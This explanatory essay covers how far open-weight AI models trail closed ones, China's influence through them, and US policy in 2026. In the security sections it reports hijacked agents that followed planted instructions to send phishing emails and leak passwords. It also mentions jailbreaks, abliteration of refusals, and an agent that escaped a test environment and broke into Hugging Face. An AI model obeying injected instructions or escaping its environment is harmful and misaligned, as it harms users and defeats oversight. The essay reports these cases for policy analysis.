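Raschka, who writes books about language models, measures how many days open-weight models are behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.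 Measured in days, Ergo was therefore almost as far behind Kimi as Kimi was behind the best closed models.

The lag depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but 52 days behind when it launched on Moonshot's API. The 52-day figure is fairer for comparing Moonshot with Anthropic as developers. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the companies' in-house models could be greater.

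His older figures show that the gap has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. On this measure, open-weight models were about as close to the frontier in mid-2024 as they are now. The larger change is that the leading open model now comes from Moonshot instead of Meta, which supports the view that the United States has lost ground in open models.

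Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. In September, Mozilla cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate of an average lag of about four months. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

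Mozilla found a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, simplified METR's method to get the rates. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging models from different periods on one set of benchmarks, since every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Old tests can make the gap look smaller than it is once the best models all score near the maximum.

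At its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had done so well against the frontier before. By early December, EconoTimes gave its score as 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of the index, which could explain why Kimi's score fell. Anthropic and OpenAI also released stronger models in November, which would have widened the gap under any version.

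Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's newsletter, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported the finding on the day K3.1 Pro launched. K3.1 Pro is unlikely to close this gap because Moonshot decided to cut hacking data.

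Amazon's comparison shows how much the gap varies by task. All the scores below are percentages or points out of 100.

| Benchmark | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
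| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | Ergo, 31.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | Ergo, 20.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

Kimi's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is well supported, since Moonshot reported 65.7% and Artificial Analysis 67.2%. On coding tasks like those in the first two rows, a customer might not notice any difference in quality between Kimi and the best closed models. On Amazon's longest tasks, the best closed model scored more than three times as high as any open one, so a company handing over a large project still has a strong reason to pay for a closed model.

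## Whether wide use gives China influence, and how the US should respond

Wide use of Chinese models gives China some influence, but how much depends on the kind of influence. The evidence is strongest for influence over research, and weaker for the claims that users will come to depend on China, that Chinese companies will earn a great deal from the models, and that the models will change what people abroad read.

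### Dependence on future releases

A company that builds a product on Qwen adapts its prompts, tests and often its fine-tuning to that model. If Alibaba later stopped publishing weights or attached expensive terms to them, the company would have to pay or redo this work for another model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, compared this risk to the history of the Chinese telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about both in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund its removal. According to the 2026 report, China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to profit from this dependence.

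The comparison with Huawei holds only in part. A carrier that drops Huawei has to replace physical equipment, whereas a customer who uses Kimi through a hosting company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Moonshot also can't take back downloaded weights. It can only stop updating them, though old models lose their appeal quickly, as Llama did. China therefore has influence over such a customer only while the next Chinese model is clearly better value than the alternatives, and the American open-weight releases of 2026 have increased the number of alternatives.

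Public bodies may find it harder to switch models. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, most governments and universities will never have the resources to train a frontier model, so they will adapt open ones to local languages and laws and build them into public services. An agency that switches after doing this has more work to redo than a startup does.

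### Research and the ATOM Project

Researchers who want to test a new training method need a model whose weights they can change. One such method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in August 2025 that researchers had done most of this work on Qwen because it was strong in mathematics and coding. Alibaba benefits because a method that outsiders develop on Qwen will probably work on its next version.

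The researchers take a risk because Alibaba does not publish its training data. If Qwen was trained on problems similar to those used to test a new method, the method could look better than it is, and nobody outside Alibaba could check. Even so, many researchers would miss the Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all of them would be a "big problem for doing research."

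The best reply is that anyone can use published research. In Lambert's own example, Google invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. American labs can read a paper about Qwen as easily as Alibaba can. Chinese developers influence which models academics study and which problems they work on, but that gives them no exclusive right to the results.

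Lambert proposed the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to win this influence back. He called for at least one American lab, and preferably several, to train open models on 10,000 or more leading chips. He counted at least five Chinese labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one, and compared Meta to a single runner racing against five. He wanted the chips concentrated because he thought many small projects would not produce a leading model. A cluster of that size would also let a lab run experiments while it trains its main model.

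Lambert set the target in chips instead of dollars, and he called the often-quoted $5 million for training DeepSeek V3 misleading about the real cost of such work. For a rough idea of the scale, suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour:

10,000 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $175 million a year

Salaries and data would come on top. Few universities could afford this, but a government or a large technology company could.

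He asked for frontier open models within six to twelve months. Sixteen months later, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have published capable ones, which is part of what he wanted. But he also wanted training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), and companies rarely publish the data. A company that releases weights for commercial reasons can also change its mind, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

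### Revenue, chips and cloud services

Kyle Chan of Brookings compares Chinese AI to Chinese cars and consumer electronics, which took market share from American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on customers' fees to pay for their data centres, so they could struggle to recover those costs if enough customers moved to cheaper models.

The Chinese developers' income has been small. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Revenue had doubled every year since 2022, and in July 2026 the company's market value was $65 billion, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. Investors clearly expect future sales to be much larger.

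Much of the money spent on Chinese models also goes to other companies. For example, 8090 paid the American host Groq to run Kimi. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026), who writes the newsletter Stratechery, points out that free weights save a host the cost of developing a model but not the cost of running it. Thompson also doubts that Kimi K3 is as cheap as it looks. Its output tokens cost half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it reportedly needs significantly more of them, and the saving on output would disappear if it needed twice as many.

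Chinese chipmakers could gain too. Alibaba's cloud division said that K3 runs on servers with its own Zhenwu M890 chips, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The article also reports that another computing platform has adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend 910C. If popular models work well on these chips, foreign customers have less reason to insist on Nvidia's. So far there is evidence that K3 runs on Chinese chips, but not that the chips are selling abroad. The same weights also run on Nvidia's chips, so K3's popularity helps Nvidia as well.

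### Control over what models say

How a developer trains a model shapes its answers to political questions, and everyone who builds on the model starts with those answers. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

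Two months later, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of questions in four languages and measured the share of the party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, close to the figure for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier DeepSeek results because CAISI had changed the questions.

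The bias therefore mainly affects people who ask in Chinese, including the many who live outside China. It matters much less to an American startup that uses Kimi to write code. A company can also fine-tune a model to answer differently, but it has to notice the bias first.

### Security tests

CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, also covered security. In one test, AI agents came across malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly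 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The security tests support a narrower conclusion, that DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to manipulate. Any criminal could exploit that weakness, so it gives Beijing no special power over users. A planted flaw would give it that power, but the tests measured resistance to outside attackers and didn't check for planted flaws.

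CAISI's later results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were better. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model, though not as long as closed American models. Chinese models therefore differ in how well they resist hijacking, and a buyer has to test each one.

### The distillation accusations

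US officials also claim that Chinese companies improved their models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes far less computing than learning the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in 2026, and the White House made the same accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

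On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

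China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that companies everywhere use distillation, that some American ones have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if the US used the issue to suppress its companies. This response defends the practice more than it denies that the six companies did it. It also does not address permission. Anyone may download Qwen and train on its outputs, subject to its licence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and object to this use.

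The claim that distillation is "the core" of Chinese development is harder to support. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used in the first stage of a model's training. They could still matter a great deal in later stages, where a small number of good worked examples can teach a skill. Chan takes distillation seriously as a problem, but he thinks the narrow gap between K3 and the best American models is hard to explain by distillation alone. He also credits China's talent and resources.

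If the agencies are right, China's influence rests partly on continued access to American models. Anthropic has tried to cut off that access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped letting users edit the record of a conversation, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. The next Chinese releases will be a useful test of the agencies' view, because developers that depended on distillation should fall further behind.

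### The dispute after Kimi K3

K3's launch in July 2026 turned these concerns into a policy debate. Within days, the Trump administration was considering security warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchases to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the administration was also considering an executive order restricting Americans' access to the models.

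Supporters of restrictions can argue that acting early would be easier. The House committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track, so each year of delay would leave more to remove. Restrictions would also deny Chinese companies a market for abilities they may have copied. But a ban would take away models that researchers and startups rely on without replacing them, and it wouldn't stop people who ignored it. Nearly 200 American startups asked the government not to cut off access, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, which has an obvious interest in publicizing their request.

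Lambert and Thompson think the US should compete. Thompson expects the leading closed labs to do well regardless and wants the country to make American open models possible. This addresses more of the concerns about influence than a ban would, because it gives researchers and companies an alternative to Chinese models. The House committee's first recommendation was also to build an American alternative. The main objection to public funding is that Amazon, Meta and Nvidia already pay for open models themselves. Public money is easier to justify for the fully open models Lambert wants, because companies have little commercial reason to produce them.

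Much of the industry mainly wanted the government not to intervene. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from getting locked in to one supplier and let many people look for flaws, and they warned against "premature restrictions". They also asked for some help, including computing power for startups and researchers. They defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

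Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already warned that safety rules for open models could protect the largest companies from competition.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had been far more hostile to open weights than the letter his employer signed. According to Scientific American, he wrote that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", and he called that future "a dystopian hellscape". A more concrete worry is that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and shrink profit margins. Thompson's point about running costs partly answers this, since customers have to pay someone for computing whether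 a model is open or closed, and a model that needs fewer tokens can be worth a higher price.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position three days after the letter. He opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, wherever it comes from. Open weights concern him in particular because the developer can't monitor their use or take them back. He fears that a biological attacker could move quickly, while a defence would take years to build. Anthropic would gain from weaker open competitors, but his argument does not depend on that.

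The government tests support him on safeguards. CAISI notes that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its refusals, for example by abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American test where it trailed the top US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten, but the testers had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions.

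Open models also reach dangerous abilities soon after closed ones. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, and Epoch AI's estimate is similar. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

Closed models have caused harm as well. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. That is a reason to test open and closed models alike, as Amodei proposes, rather than regulate open weights alone. But an American testing law can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, which threaten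 it too.

### What the US government had decided by December 2026

The US had not banned private companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In mid-October, Zhou reported that the government had still not listed any company over distillation and was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

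The firmest decision was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule could make future Chinese models harder to train, but it does not affect weights already on Hugging Face. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but not on weights that are already public.

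Two days after the chip rule, Reuters reported that officials were considering making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. One example was Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). To comply, companies would have to know which models they use, but a firm that buys software from a supplier may not know that it contains a fine-tuned version of Qwen.
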